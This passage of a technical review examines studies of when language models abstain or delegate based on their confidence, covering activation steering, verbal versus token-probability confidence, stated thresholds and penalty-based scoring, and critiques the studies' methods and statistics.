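6. They scaled the direction to 3% of the typical size of the residual stream at that layer, and multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2.

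Then they added the direction at one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 new questions with the option to abstain. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. Steering had the largest effect in the middle of the network, around layer 31. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention fell steadily from 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

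Over the same range, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If Gemma still answered under high-confidence steering every question it had answered under low-confidence steering, the additional answers were right about 51% of the time. The answers it withheld under low-confidence steering were therefore only slightly less accurate than the ones it gave.

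#### Confidence or the decision rule?

Steering could reduce abstention by raising the model's confidence or by making the model more likely to answer at the same confidence. Kumaran and colleagues separated the two with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each measured intermediate step. They measured the shift in confidence as the change in confidence in the best real option minus the change in confidence in abstaining. They measured the change in the abstention rule as the change in the probability of abstaining at the same confidence. The shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and the change in the rule accounted for 26%. Controlling for question difficulty raised the share from confidence to 71%.

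These percentages are not shares of a single total, because effects in a logistic model don't add exactly. On the scale of the fitted model, the total effect was −0.82, but the effect through confidence (−0.55), the effect through the rule (−0.22) and the remaining direct effect (−0.32) add up to −1.09. The analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the intermediate steps and abstention.

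A more serious problem is how the analysis defines confidence. Gemma always picked its most likely token, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every real option, meaning the margin was negative. The first intermediate step is the change in this margin. This change was bound to predict abstention well, because the sign of the margin determines whether Gemma abstains.

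The directions have a similar weakness. They came from trials that offered abstention, and the ranking in step 3 counted confidence in the abstention option. In the low group, that option averaged 0.27, close to the 0.29 for the chosen answer. The directions could therefore represent how confident Gemma is in its answer or how close it is to abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues deliberately used these trials because a steering direction normally comes from the setting in which it will be used. The experiment shows that something inside Gemma controls abstention in a graded way. Testing whether this is confidence in the answer would require a direction built from trials that don't offer abstention.

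### Stated confidence and the choice to commit

Kumaran (2026) built such directions in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a study mainly of what verbal confidence measures. A model first answered a question from a prompt that didn't mention abstention. In a separate prompt, it saw its answer and rated its confidence, using either the ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. Later it saw the answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a user, or to abstain, which would send "I don't know". The user was fictitious, and the standard prompt included the same cautions as before.

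Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning first. Each was given the SimpleQA questions and science and engineering questions that Kumaran took from MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. In every combination, the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

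For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated the AUROC for the later choice and subtracted the AUROC for correctness on the same trials. A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's choice better than it predicts whether the model is right.

| Measure | Models | Combinations | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, in phrases | Non-reasoning | 8 | +0.13 |
| Verbal, as a number | Non-reasoning | 7 | +0.20 |
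| Log-probability | Non-reasoning | 8 | +0.02 |
| Verbal, in phrases | Reasoning | 16 | +0.16 |
| Log-probability | Reasoning | 7 | −0.03 |

The second row has only seven combinations because Gemma 4 gave more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers a confidence of exactly 100, which leaves almost no differences in confidence to rank them by.

A gap on its own proves little, as Kumaran points out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% confidence in half its answers and 90% in the other half, and withholds the 60% answers. Its confidence predicts which answers it withholds with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because many of the 60% answers are right and a few of the 90% answers are wrong. The gap is 0.30, larger than any of the eight gaps for confidence expressed in phrases, even though the model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

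#### Removing the shared part

Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that a straight-line fit on log-probability confidence could predict, and tested whether the remainder predicted abstention and correctness. It still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is chance level. In the reverse test, the remainder of log-probability confidence predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.

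The paper interprets verbal confidence as a combination of an estimate of correctness and a separate readiness to commit. It argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither abstention nor correctness. This holds only if the noise affects the reported confidence but not the choice to abstain. In the account the paper describes, the model abstains whenever its noisy confidence falls below a threshold, so the noise affects which answers it withholds. The remainder should then predict abstention but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. The test therefore doesn't distinguish a readiness to commit from noise that affects both the reported confidence and the choice to abstain.

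In several combinations, answers with a lower remainder were correct slightly more often, which rules out one alternative, that verbal confidence holds evidence about correctness that the token probabilities miss. The prompts for verbal confidence and for the choice both show the model its previous answer, whereas the token probabilities are taken before it answers. Verbal confidence and the choice may also agree partly because they are measured in such similar settings.

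After the shared part was removed, the two measures predicted abstention about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. The gaps therefore don't show that verbal confidence is the better predictor. Its gap is large mainly because it separates right answers from wrong ones poorly.

#### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four models that reason in writing before they answer: Gemini 3 Flash preview, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. Two more question sets brought the total to four, including Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set that the models answered in free text. Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%, and the gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15.

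The comparison with log-probability confidence is weaker here. A reasoning model often gives its final answer a probability near 100%, even when its earlier reasoning was uncertain. For two of the question sets, Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and read the probabilities there. These were available in only seven combinations, and in four of those they predicted correctness less well than verbal confidence did. The models also had their own reasoning as input both when they rated their confidence and when they chose whether to commit. A phrase such as "I'm not certain" in that reasoning could have both lowered the rating and prompted the abstention.

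#### Gemma 4's activity before the choice

In Gemma 4, Kumaran recorded the residual stream at the token right after the answer, before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining. A simple classifier trained on these recordings predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. Another classifier, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached about 0.66. Predictions of abstention reached only 0.68 when based on recordings from the end of the question, before the options and the answer, so most of the signal did not simply reflect how hard the question looked.

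The steering directions came from the same recordings. One was the difference between the recordings for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and those for the 100 with the lowest, and the other was computed the same way from log-probability confidence. The two directions overlapped, so Kumaran subtracted from each the part that pointed along the other. Kumaran then added each remainder to the residual stream at the end of the prompt that asked for the choice, at 12% of the stream's size. The earlier experiment had used at most 6%.

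Steering Gemma 4 towards low verbal confidence raised abstention. Steering it towards high verbal confidence lowered abstention by a smaller amount, possibly because the baseline was only about 15%. Steering along the remainder of the log-probability confidence direction also changed abstention. These results partly address the objection to the first steering experiment, because neither direction came from a prompt that offered abstention. However, they come from one model, with 200 test questions per condition. In Gemma 3, the two directions were so similar (a cosine of about 0.8, where 1 means identical) that Kumaran didn't try to separate their effects.

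### Handing the question to a teammate

All of these experiments take a confidence score from the model, in words or in token probabilities. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, instead tested models without asking how sure they were, using a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a test. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions and whether a teammate answered each one correctly. It then gets different questions and either answers each one itself or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's number of correct answers.

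The game's implied threshold is the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, as they should. But some hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate who had got everything right, where the implied threshold is 100%. OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in all but one of the comparisons. Ackerman suspects that later training gives models these tendencies.

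Ackerman tested whether the models delegated the right questions by comparing each decision with the model's result on the same question in an earlier test. The measure was a partial correlation, which here means the correlation after controlling for signs of difficulty such as topic and question length. It never exceeded about 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also compared the decisions with entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the options and low when it is concentrated on one. The best model reached almost 0.5 on this measure. More recent models generally did better on both measures.

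Surface cues mattered much more than in the work of Kumaran and colleagues. They often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did, and nearly 30% of the significant effects were in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at them. The two studies may disagree because Ackerman used a stronger rival predictor, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. A model can judge well which questions people find hard without any access to its own uncertainty, and none of the predictors in Phase 2 measured that ability.

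Ackerman also checked whether delegating was just another token competing with the answers. The same concern applies to option 5 in Phase 2. In one version of the game, the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. Uncertainty still predicted the choice, but less strongly. In a simpler game, the model gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one and could pass. The results were broadly similar, though passing depended more on how hard the question would be for people.

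Few models benefited from these abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team was more accurate than both the model and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

### Monotone in confidence, with the threshold left open

Across these studies, models tended to abstain or delegate more when their confidence was lower, with many exceptions on individual questions. The tendency appears with token probabilities, with stated confidence and when the model doesn't report its confidence. Steering experiments give some evidence that it isn't a coincidence. Kumaran and colleagues grouped abstention rates by confidence, and the rates were close enough to the fitted curves to make a large reversal of the trend unlikely.

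These experiments don't test whether a model follows a confidence threshold, because the prompts didn't state one. Suppose two models both abstain half the time at 77% confidence when the prompt only advises caution. When told to answer if they are at least 50% sure, the first starts answering at 50% and the second doesn't change its behavior. Phases 1 and 2 would give identical results for both models. Steering wouldn't distinguish them either, because it changes a model's internal activity but not the instruction.

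The implicit threshold depends on the prompt's wording. When Kumaran removed the cautionary sentences from the prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the SimpleQA questions fell from 72% to 35%, while the gaps for verbal confidence remained. A few sentences can therefore shift a model's implicit threshold, but a model that abstains more when told to be careful may still behave the same at stated thresholds of 60% and 90%.

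## Experiments that state a confidence threshold

In Phase 4 of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues stated a confidence threshold in the prompt and varied it to test whether models follow it. They did this partly because Kalai and colleagues had proposed putting confidence targets in prompts. Phase 4 used the same 1,000 four-option questions as the earlier phases and the same four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

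The prompt told the model to pick an answer, and then to rate from 0 to 100 the probability that an all-knowing oracle would judge it correct, without writing the rating down. If the rating was above the threshold, the model had to output the number of its answer. If the rating was below, it had to output "5", which meant that it wanted advice from an oracle language model. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. (Qwen seems to have faced only ten of the 11 thresholds. Its tables list 10,000 trials, and dropping one question from an analysis removes ten of them.)

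The lowest and highest thresholds are a useful check on whether a model follows the instruction. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so the model should never output "5" at a threshold of 0%, 10% or 20%. At 100%, it should output "5" on every question where it is not completely certain.

### How often GPT-4o abstained

Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as increasing with the threshold in all four models. They show the rates at each threshold only in charts and report no test comparing neighbouring thresholds. Their statistics therefore establish an overall rise but don't rule out a small fall from one threshold to the next. Moon gives one of GPT-4o's rates, reporting that it abstained on 47% of questions at the 10% threshold, where it should have abstained on none.

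A pseudo-R² compares a fitted curve with a constant rate, so GPT-4o's overall abstention rate can be calculated from the reported values. It is about 64% of all 11,000 trials. A model with an average confidence of 64%, which was GPT-4o's accuracy in Phase 1, would have abstained on about 38% of trials if it had followed every threshold. The same statistics imply that the best-fitting S-shaped curve based on the threshold alone rises from about 35% abstention at a threshold of 0% to 66% at 50% and 88% at 100%. At the 10% threshold the curve gives 41%, six points below the actual rate, so the real rates are not quite S-shaped at the low end.

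The answers GPT-4o gave became only slightly more accurate as the threshold rose, by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase. At that rate, if 65% of its answers were right at a threshold of 0%, about 75% would be right at a threshold of 90%. A calibrated model that followed the instruction would be right more than 90% of the time at that threshold.

### Ordered but misplaced

For GPT-4o, the fitted rule has a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6, so

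50% point = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

This gives about 10% at 60% confidence, 46% at 80% and 64% at 90%. A model that followed the instruction would have 50% points of 60%, 80% and 90%.

If GPT-4o is 80% confident and the stated threshold is 77%, it should answer. But the threshold is 30.6 points above the level at which it abstains half the time, so with a policy temperature of 31, its chance of abstaining is σ(30.6/31), or about 73%. This behavior is ordered, because GPT-4o abstains more when the threshold is higher and when its confidence is lower, but misplaced, because it switches to abstaining more than 30 points too early.

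At confidences below 54%, the 50% point is negative, so GPT-4o is more likely than not to ask for advice even at a threshold of 0%, where it should always answer. At a threshold of 100% and a confidence of 90%, it should abstain, but the rule gives it a 24% chance of answering.

A user who knew the rule could partly correct for it. To make GPT-4o switch at 80% confidence, the user would state a threshold of 46%. But this wouldn't make the switch any sharper, and no threshold between 0% and 100% would make the model switch at 50% confidence.

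| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | 50% point at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31 | 10% | 46% | 64% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29 | 37% | 67% | 82% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39 | 55% | 76% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 17 | 41% | 54% | 60% |
| Perfect follower | 1 | 0 | near 0 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The other three models were also ordered in this sense. The effects of threshold and confidence are too strong to be chance. The weakest, the effect of confidence for Gemma, has a z value of 16.4, which is still about 5 after dividing by √11, a generous allowance for the repeated questions.

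Kumaran and colleagues call DeepSeek "essentially well-calibrated" because its scale is close to 1 and its shift is small. But the 50% points in the table leave out the term for question difficulty. At average difficulty, DeepSeek's 50% point at 80% confidence rises from 76% to about 96%. Gemma's rises to 62%, Qwen's rises to 70%, and GPT-4o's falls by about 3 points. DeepSeek therefore switches too late on a typical question, while the other three models switch too early.

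DeepSeek also switches least sharply from answering to abstaining. At 80% confidence and average difficulty, its chance of abstaining rises only from 8% at a threshold of 0% to 52% at 100%. Random sampling probably explains some of this. The other models always picked their most likely token, but the team had to sample DeepSeek's replies with some randomness to obtain the token probabilities.

Confidence mattered less to Gemma's abstention than to the other models'. The threshold alone explained Gemma's abstention far better than theirs, with a pseudo-R² of 0.342, and adding confidence raised this only to 0.368. For GPT-4o, adding confidence raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. Gemma was thus better at adjusting how often it abstained than at choosing the right questions to abstain on.

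### Choosing a prompt for Gemma

Gemma's results come from a different prompt. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on an average of 34.4% above that. At a threshold of 70%, it still answered more than 95% of questions, although it got only 55% right in Phase 1.

Kumaran and colleagues report that the threshold had no statistically significant effect under this prompt (p = 0.086). This is hard to reconcile with the jump in rates from under 5% to 34%, which is many times its standard error with 1,000 questions per threshold. Taken at face value, the rates show that the model did respond to the threshold, but only at the very top of the range.

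The team then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. For the main experiment, the team used the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at that threshold, where Gemma abstained on all questions. This paraphrase has the same meaning as the original prompt. It replaces the instruction not to output a rating yet with one to keep the judgment internal, and "more than T % confident" with "should your confidence be above" the threshold.

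The team chose Gemma's prompt for its high abstention at the top threshold, so abstention rises overall if the rate at low thresholds is any lower. The main Gemma result therefore shows that at least one wording makes Gemma abstain more as the threshold rises, which is a weaker claim than that Gemma follows thresholds. Gemma's policy temperature of 17, the sharpest of the four, also can't be compared with the others, because the team used the original prompt for those models without looking for a better one.

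However, other prompts besides the chosen one also worked. A prompt that made Gemma abstain on everything would have met the selection criterion too, but the strong effect of the threshold shows that the chosen prompt didn't do this. The team didn't select for a link between abstention and confidence, so there is no obvious reason to expect the selection to produce one. The averages over all 20 paraphrases, plotted in the supplement, are a better guide to Gemma's typical behavior than the chosen prompt, but an average can rise steadily even when individual prompts produce dips.

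Seven of the 20 paraphrases produced less than 80% abstention at a threshold that almost no answer can meet. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek were tested with only one wording, so their fitted values could be just as sensitive to wording.

### Did the models compare two numbers?

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the fitted rule as a noisy comparison, in which the model abstains when the threshold is above its confidence. The equation adds an effect of the threshold to an effect of confidence, so it would also fit the decisions of a model that never compares the two numbers. Such a model could choose "5" more often when it is unsure and, separately, more often when the prompt contains a higher percentage.

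Phase 2, which had no stated threshold, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The table shows how much the odds of abstaining fell when confidence rose by ten points.

| Model | No stated threshold | Stated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 44% |
| Qwen 80B | 36% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 33% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 42% | 24% |

If stating a threshold had made the models compare their confidence with it, a ten-point difference in confidence should affect abstention a lot near the threshold and hardly at all far from it. Instead, the average effect was about the same as before in GPT-4o and Qwen, and smaller in Gemma and DeepSeek. The models may be reacting only to the size of the stated number, but a very noisy comparison could also produce these results. It would help to test the models with a reversed instruction, such as to ask for advice if the chance of being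 *wrong* is above 20%, so that a higher percentage calls for less abstention. A model that reacts only to the size of the number would instead abstain more as the percentage rose.

The fits also use log-probability confidence from Phase 1 instead of the rating that the prompt asked for, which nobody saw. If GPT-4o silently rated its answer at 46 whenever its log-probability confidence was 80%, it would be applying the threshold correctly to a rating that was far too low. Its decisions would look the same as those of a model that rated its answers accurately but applied the threshold incorrectly.

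Verbal confidence, which the team collected separately, is arguably closer to the rating in the prompt. For Gemma, it predicted abstention better than log-probability confidence did. Adding it to the other predictors raised the pseudo-R² by about 0.03 for GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen, but by only 0.002 for DeepSeek. So some of the apparent noise comes from measuring the wrong kind of confidence. Even with both kinds of confidence and every other predictor, the pseudo-R² was only 0.15 for DeepSeek, 0.26 for Qwen, 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Gemma.

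#### What "5" meant

In Phase 4, models abstained by asking an oracle for advice. Asking carried no penalty, so a model had good reason to ask on every question, whatever the threshold. This might explain why GPT-4o asked for advice on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. It can't be the full explanation, since Gemma almost never asked under nearly the same instruction. But a model that readily asks for help may be less ready to write "I don't know", so the 50% points may not carry over to prompts where that is the only way to abstain.

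#### No room to reason

GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen could write at most three tokens, so they had to do any rating of confidence and any comparison with the threshold in the computation that produced a single digit. They might do better if they could write the steps down. DeepSeek had a limit of 5,000 tokens because it kept writing more than the requested digit, and its switch between answering and abstaining was the most gradual of the four. This is only weak evidence that extra writing doesn't help, because DeepSeek's random sampling also made the switch more gradual. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to models that reason before answering.

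### The missing count of reversals

The fitted rule is monotone by construction, and Kumaran and colleagues do not report how often a model abstained on a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. The fitted curve is compatible with almost any rate of such reversals. For example, two kinds of behavior would produce the same curve for questions on which GPT-4o is 80% confident. If each question had its own fixed switching point, and these points were spread around 46%, no question would switch back. If GPT-4o instead made an independent random choice at each threshold, with the fitted probabilities, more than 90% of these questions would switch back somewhere in the sweep.

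The true figure for GPT-4o is unlikely to be near 90%, because the model always picked its most likely token and the prompts differed only in one number. The probability it gave to "5" also rose by about 3.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the threshold. This is again an average over all questions, so it doesn't show that the probability rose steadily on each question, which would mean few reversals.

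The team has published the study's dataset and the code for the main experiments, but the data statement does not specify whether the dataset includes each model's reply at each threshold or only the questions. Anyone could count the reversals in minutes if the replies are included. Otherwise, someone would have to run the 11,000 prompts per model again, and GPT-4o's behavior might have changed since the original run.

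### A sweep with smaller open models

Moon did count reversals, in a sweep of 12 checkpoints. In that sweep, abstention also responded very differently to the threshold.

The checkpoints come from three stages of instruction tuning of four open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The models answered short factual questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, in free text. For a threshold of 75%, the plain prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and stated that an abstention would score as 75% correct. The restricted prompt also told it to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained. The named models are the final, released versions, and the last four rows are models outside the main set.

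| Model | Plain, 50% | Plain, 75% | Plain, 90% | Restricted, 50% | Restricted, 75% | Restricted, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 54 | 59 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
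| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 67 | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

With the plain prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 5.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 6.3). With the restricted prompt, it lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Adding the restriction raised abstention by about 70 points. Even when the prompt stated no threshold, the restriction raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

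The average under the restricted prompt is weak evidence on its own, because abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. But Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and two other models had abstention rates between 38% and 66%, which left plenty of room, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Under the plain prompt, the clearest rise was Qwen2.5-7B's, from 53% to 59%.

A model could reasonably abstain at the same rate at every threshold if it assigned nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. OLMo 3's decisions under the restricted prompt fit this description. It abstained at every threshold on 483 of the 500 questions, and when Moon made it answer those, it got 32% right. However, the models had enough information to make better decisions. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its answer was correct, converted the token probabilities into a calibrated confidence using the known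 answers, and used ordinary code to compare that confidence with the threshold. This procedure produced answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, 71% of the answers were right.

With the plain prompt, nearly all the abstentions that Moon's grader found in OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were replies that didn't open with an abstention phrase, so some of the plain-prompt rates may reflect vague or evasive answers more than decisions to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem because "5" is an unambiguous abstention.

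#### Rewording at a single threshold

Moon also varied the wording of the prompt at the 75% threshold. The model abstained 20% of the time with the plain prompt, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of it, and 9% when asked for a brief reply. When the prompt permitted abstention without stating a threshold, the model abstained 55% of the time, far more often than when told to abstain below 75% confidence. The results from Gemma's paraphrases are consistent with this, in a larger model and a different question format.

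#### Supplying the confidence

The models might have failed only because they couldn't estimate their own confidence. Moon's experiment tests this by supplying the probability, so the model only has to compare two percentages. The supplied probability ranged from 20% to 95%, and the threshold was 50%, 75% or 90%.

When the stated probability is between 60% and 85%, a model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. When it is 20%, 40% or 95%, this change in threshold should make no difference. Moon's measure is how much the probability of answering falls in the first set of cases, minus how much it falls in the second. A model that applies the rule scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. A model that answers half the time when the stated probability equals the threshold, but shifts fairly gradually from abstaining to answering around that point, would score 0.22.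 The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

When the prompt contained only the numbers and the rule, with no question, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored 0.30 to 0.51. These models could therefore compare a probability with a threshold to some extent, but they hardly did so when the prompt included one of their own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 even with a question present, though on only 20 questions each. But when these two models had to judge their own answers, their abstention rate rose by only about 3 points as the threshold went from 50% to 90%, so being able to apply the rule to a given number was evidently not enough to make them abstain much more at higher thresholds.

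### Why the two sweeps disagree

The narrower range of thresholds in Moon's main comparison doesn't explain the difference. Between thresholds of 50% and 90%, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from about 66% to about 85%, while the average in Moon's sweep fell.

Size is a more plausible explanation, since GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B are probably all much larger than any model Moon tested. But size can't be the only explanation, because Gemma has 27 billion parameters, fewer than Moon's two largest models, and its abstention rate rose from low to 100% under one prompt and barely changed over most of the threshold range under another.

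The instruction to rate one's confidence first, which Moon's prompts lacked, does not seem to be enough on its own. Gemma's unsuccessful first prompt also contained it, and when Wang and colleagues told models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain, in an experiment with penalties, abstention hardly changed. The multiple-choice format may also help, because it makes abstention one more digit to choose instead of a different kind of reply.

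The sweeps also differ in how hard the researchers looked for a prompt that worked. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases when the first prompt failed on Gemma. Moon ran the sweep with two prompts and tested the rewordings only at 75%, so abstention might have risen with the threshold under one of the rewordings without anyone measuring it. A fairer comparison would fix a set of wordings in advance, run each at every threshold on both groups of models, and report all the results.

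## Experiments that state only a penalty for wrong answers

When a prompt states only that a wrong answer loses 10 points and a right one earns 1, the model must calculate for itself that it should answer only if it is at least 91% confident (10/11). If it answers when it should abstain, it may have miscalculated that threshold, overestimated its confidence, or made a decision that used neither the threshold nor its confidence.

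### Ten models and penalties up to 100

Wang and colleagues used their RiskEval framework to test ten models with penalties as high as 100, which implies a threshold of 99%, but never showed the models the threshold. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemma-3n, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two open models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next-Thinking. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

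The prompt described a careful expert test-taker, gave the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and "ABSTAIN", and asked for the model's best answer and a numeric confidence. Only the penalty changed between runs. A second model call extracted the decision, the answer and the confidence from each reply, and a third graded the answer.

Abstention and stated confidence both changed little with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, each model's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more was within two percentage points of its average over all penalties. A higher penalty should make models abstain more often, but it shouldn't change their confidence, because it doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Wang and colleagues conclude that models "almost never abstain", even when the penalty makes abstaining the better choice on most questions.

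The abstention rates appear only in plots, but the paper's tables allow a rough estimate. Normalized utility is the average score divided by 1 + L, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. It equals the share of questions answered times the difference between accuracy and the threshold t. If a model answers everything with the same accuracy, its normalized utility falls by exactly as much as t rises. On GSM8K, where the models answered nearly everything, average normalized utility was about 0.43 lower over penalties of 10 or more than over all penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same difference for GPT-5-mini was only 0.30, which is what it would be if the model had answered 69% of the questions at every penalty with the same accuracy.

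If GPT-5-mini's accuracy and abstention rate were the same at every penalty, it abstained on about 31% of that exam. The same calculation gives 18% for GPT-5-nano and 3% to 9% for the other eight models. These estimates could be off by ten points, since the method gives Qwen3-Next-Thinking an impossible answer rate of 110% on GPQA. Even so, "almost never" is a poor description of how often GPT-5-mini abstained on the hardest questions, though it apparently didn't abstain in response to the penalty.

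The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, for which the implied threshold averaged about 96%. The last column is the normalized utility each model would have had if it had answered whenever its stated confidence reached the threshold and abstained otherwise. Always abstaining would score 0.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Normalized utility | If it had acted on its confidence |
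|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemma-3n | 0.875 | 0.373 | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.181 | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
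| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |

GPT-5-mini, for example, chose whether to answer or abstain in line with its stated confidence on only about a quarter of the questions. At a penalty of 10, its normalized utility of −0.537 would mean losing 5.9 points per question. Acting on its stated confidence would have cut that loss to about one point.

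### Overconfident, or ignoring its own report?

A flat abstention curve can result from overconfidence or from a failure to act on stated confidence. At a penalty of 10, the confidence threshold for answering is 91%, so a model with a stated confidence of 94% should answer. If most of its answers are wrong, the problem is overconfidence. A model that answers with a stated confidence of 50% is not acting on that confidence.

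Qwen3-Next-Thinking is close to the overconfident case. Its average stated confidence was 93.5%, but only about 12% of its answers were right. A model that was 93.5% sure of every answer should answer until the penalty passes 14 and abstain above that, so overconfidence would explain a flat curve up to that point but not up to 100. Qwen3-Next-Thinking broke the rule on about half of the questions. When it did, its confidence was on the wrong side of the threshold by an average of only 5 points (0.025/0.508).

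GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model whose decisions to answer or abstain don't follow its reported confidence. With an average confidence of 51%, it should have started abstaining on many questions at a penalty of about 1. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions conflicted with its reported confidence on 81% of questions, and that confidence was on the wrong side of the threshold by an average of 46 percentage points. Errors in converting the penalty into a threshold could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

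The last two columns of the table separate the two causes for each model. GPT-5-nano lost 0.688 relative to always abstaining, and acting on its stated confidence would have removed 99% of that loss. Doing the same would have removed 53% of the loss for Qwen3-Next-Thinking and 40% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The rest of the loss comes from answers whose stated confidence was above the threshold when it should have been below. All ten models would still have scored below zero on this exam if they had acted on their stated confidence.

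Policy consistency alone would have given a misleading ranking. GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent than GPT-5-nano (15% against 19%), but it missed the threshold by an average of 7 points, compared with 46 for GPT-5-nano.

Wang and colleagues also note that policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and dropped abruptly at 10 and above. They describe this drop as a transition into unstable behavior, but a model that answers every question at every penalty produces the same drop.

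### The two easier sets

On GPQA Diamond, at penalties of 10 or more, the models' normalized utility ranged from −0.590 (Gemma-3n) to −0.063 (Gemini-3-Flash). If the models had acted on their stated confidence, all except Gemma-3n would have scored within 0.06 of zero. GPT-5-nano's policy consistency was 0.5%. Its stated confidence averaged 67.5%, well below the threshold for answering at any of these penalties, so abstaining would normally have counted as consistent. It must therefore have answered almost every question. Yet it seems to have abstained on nearly a fifth of Humanity's Last Exam. It may abstain more on harder questions while ignoring the penalty, or GPQA's listed answer options may make it more willing to answer.

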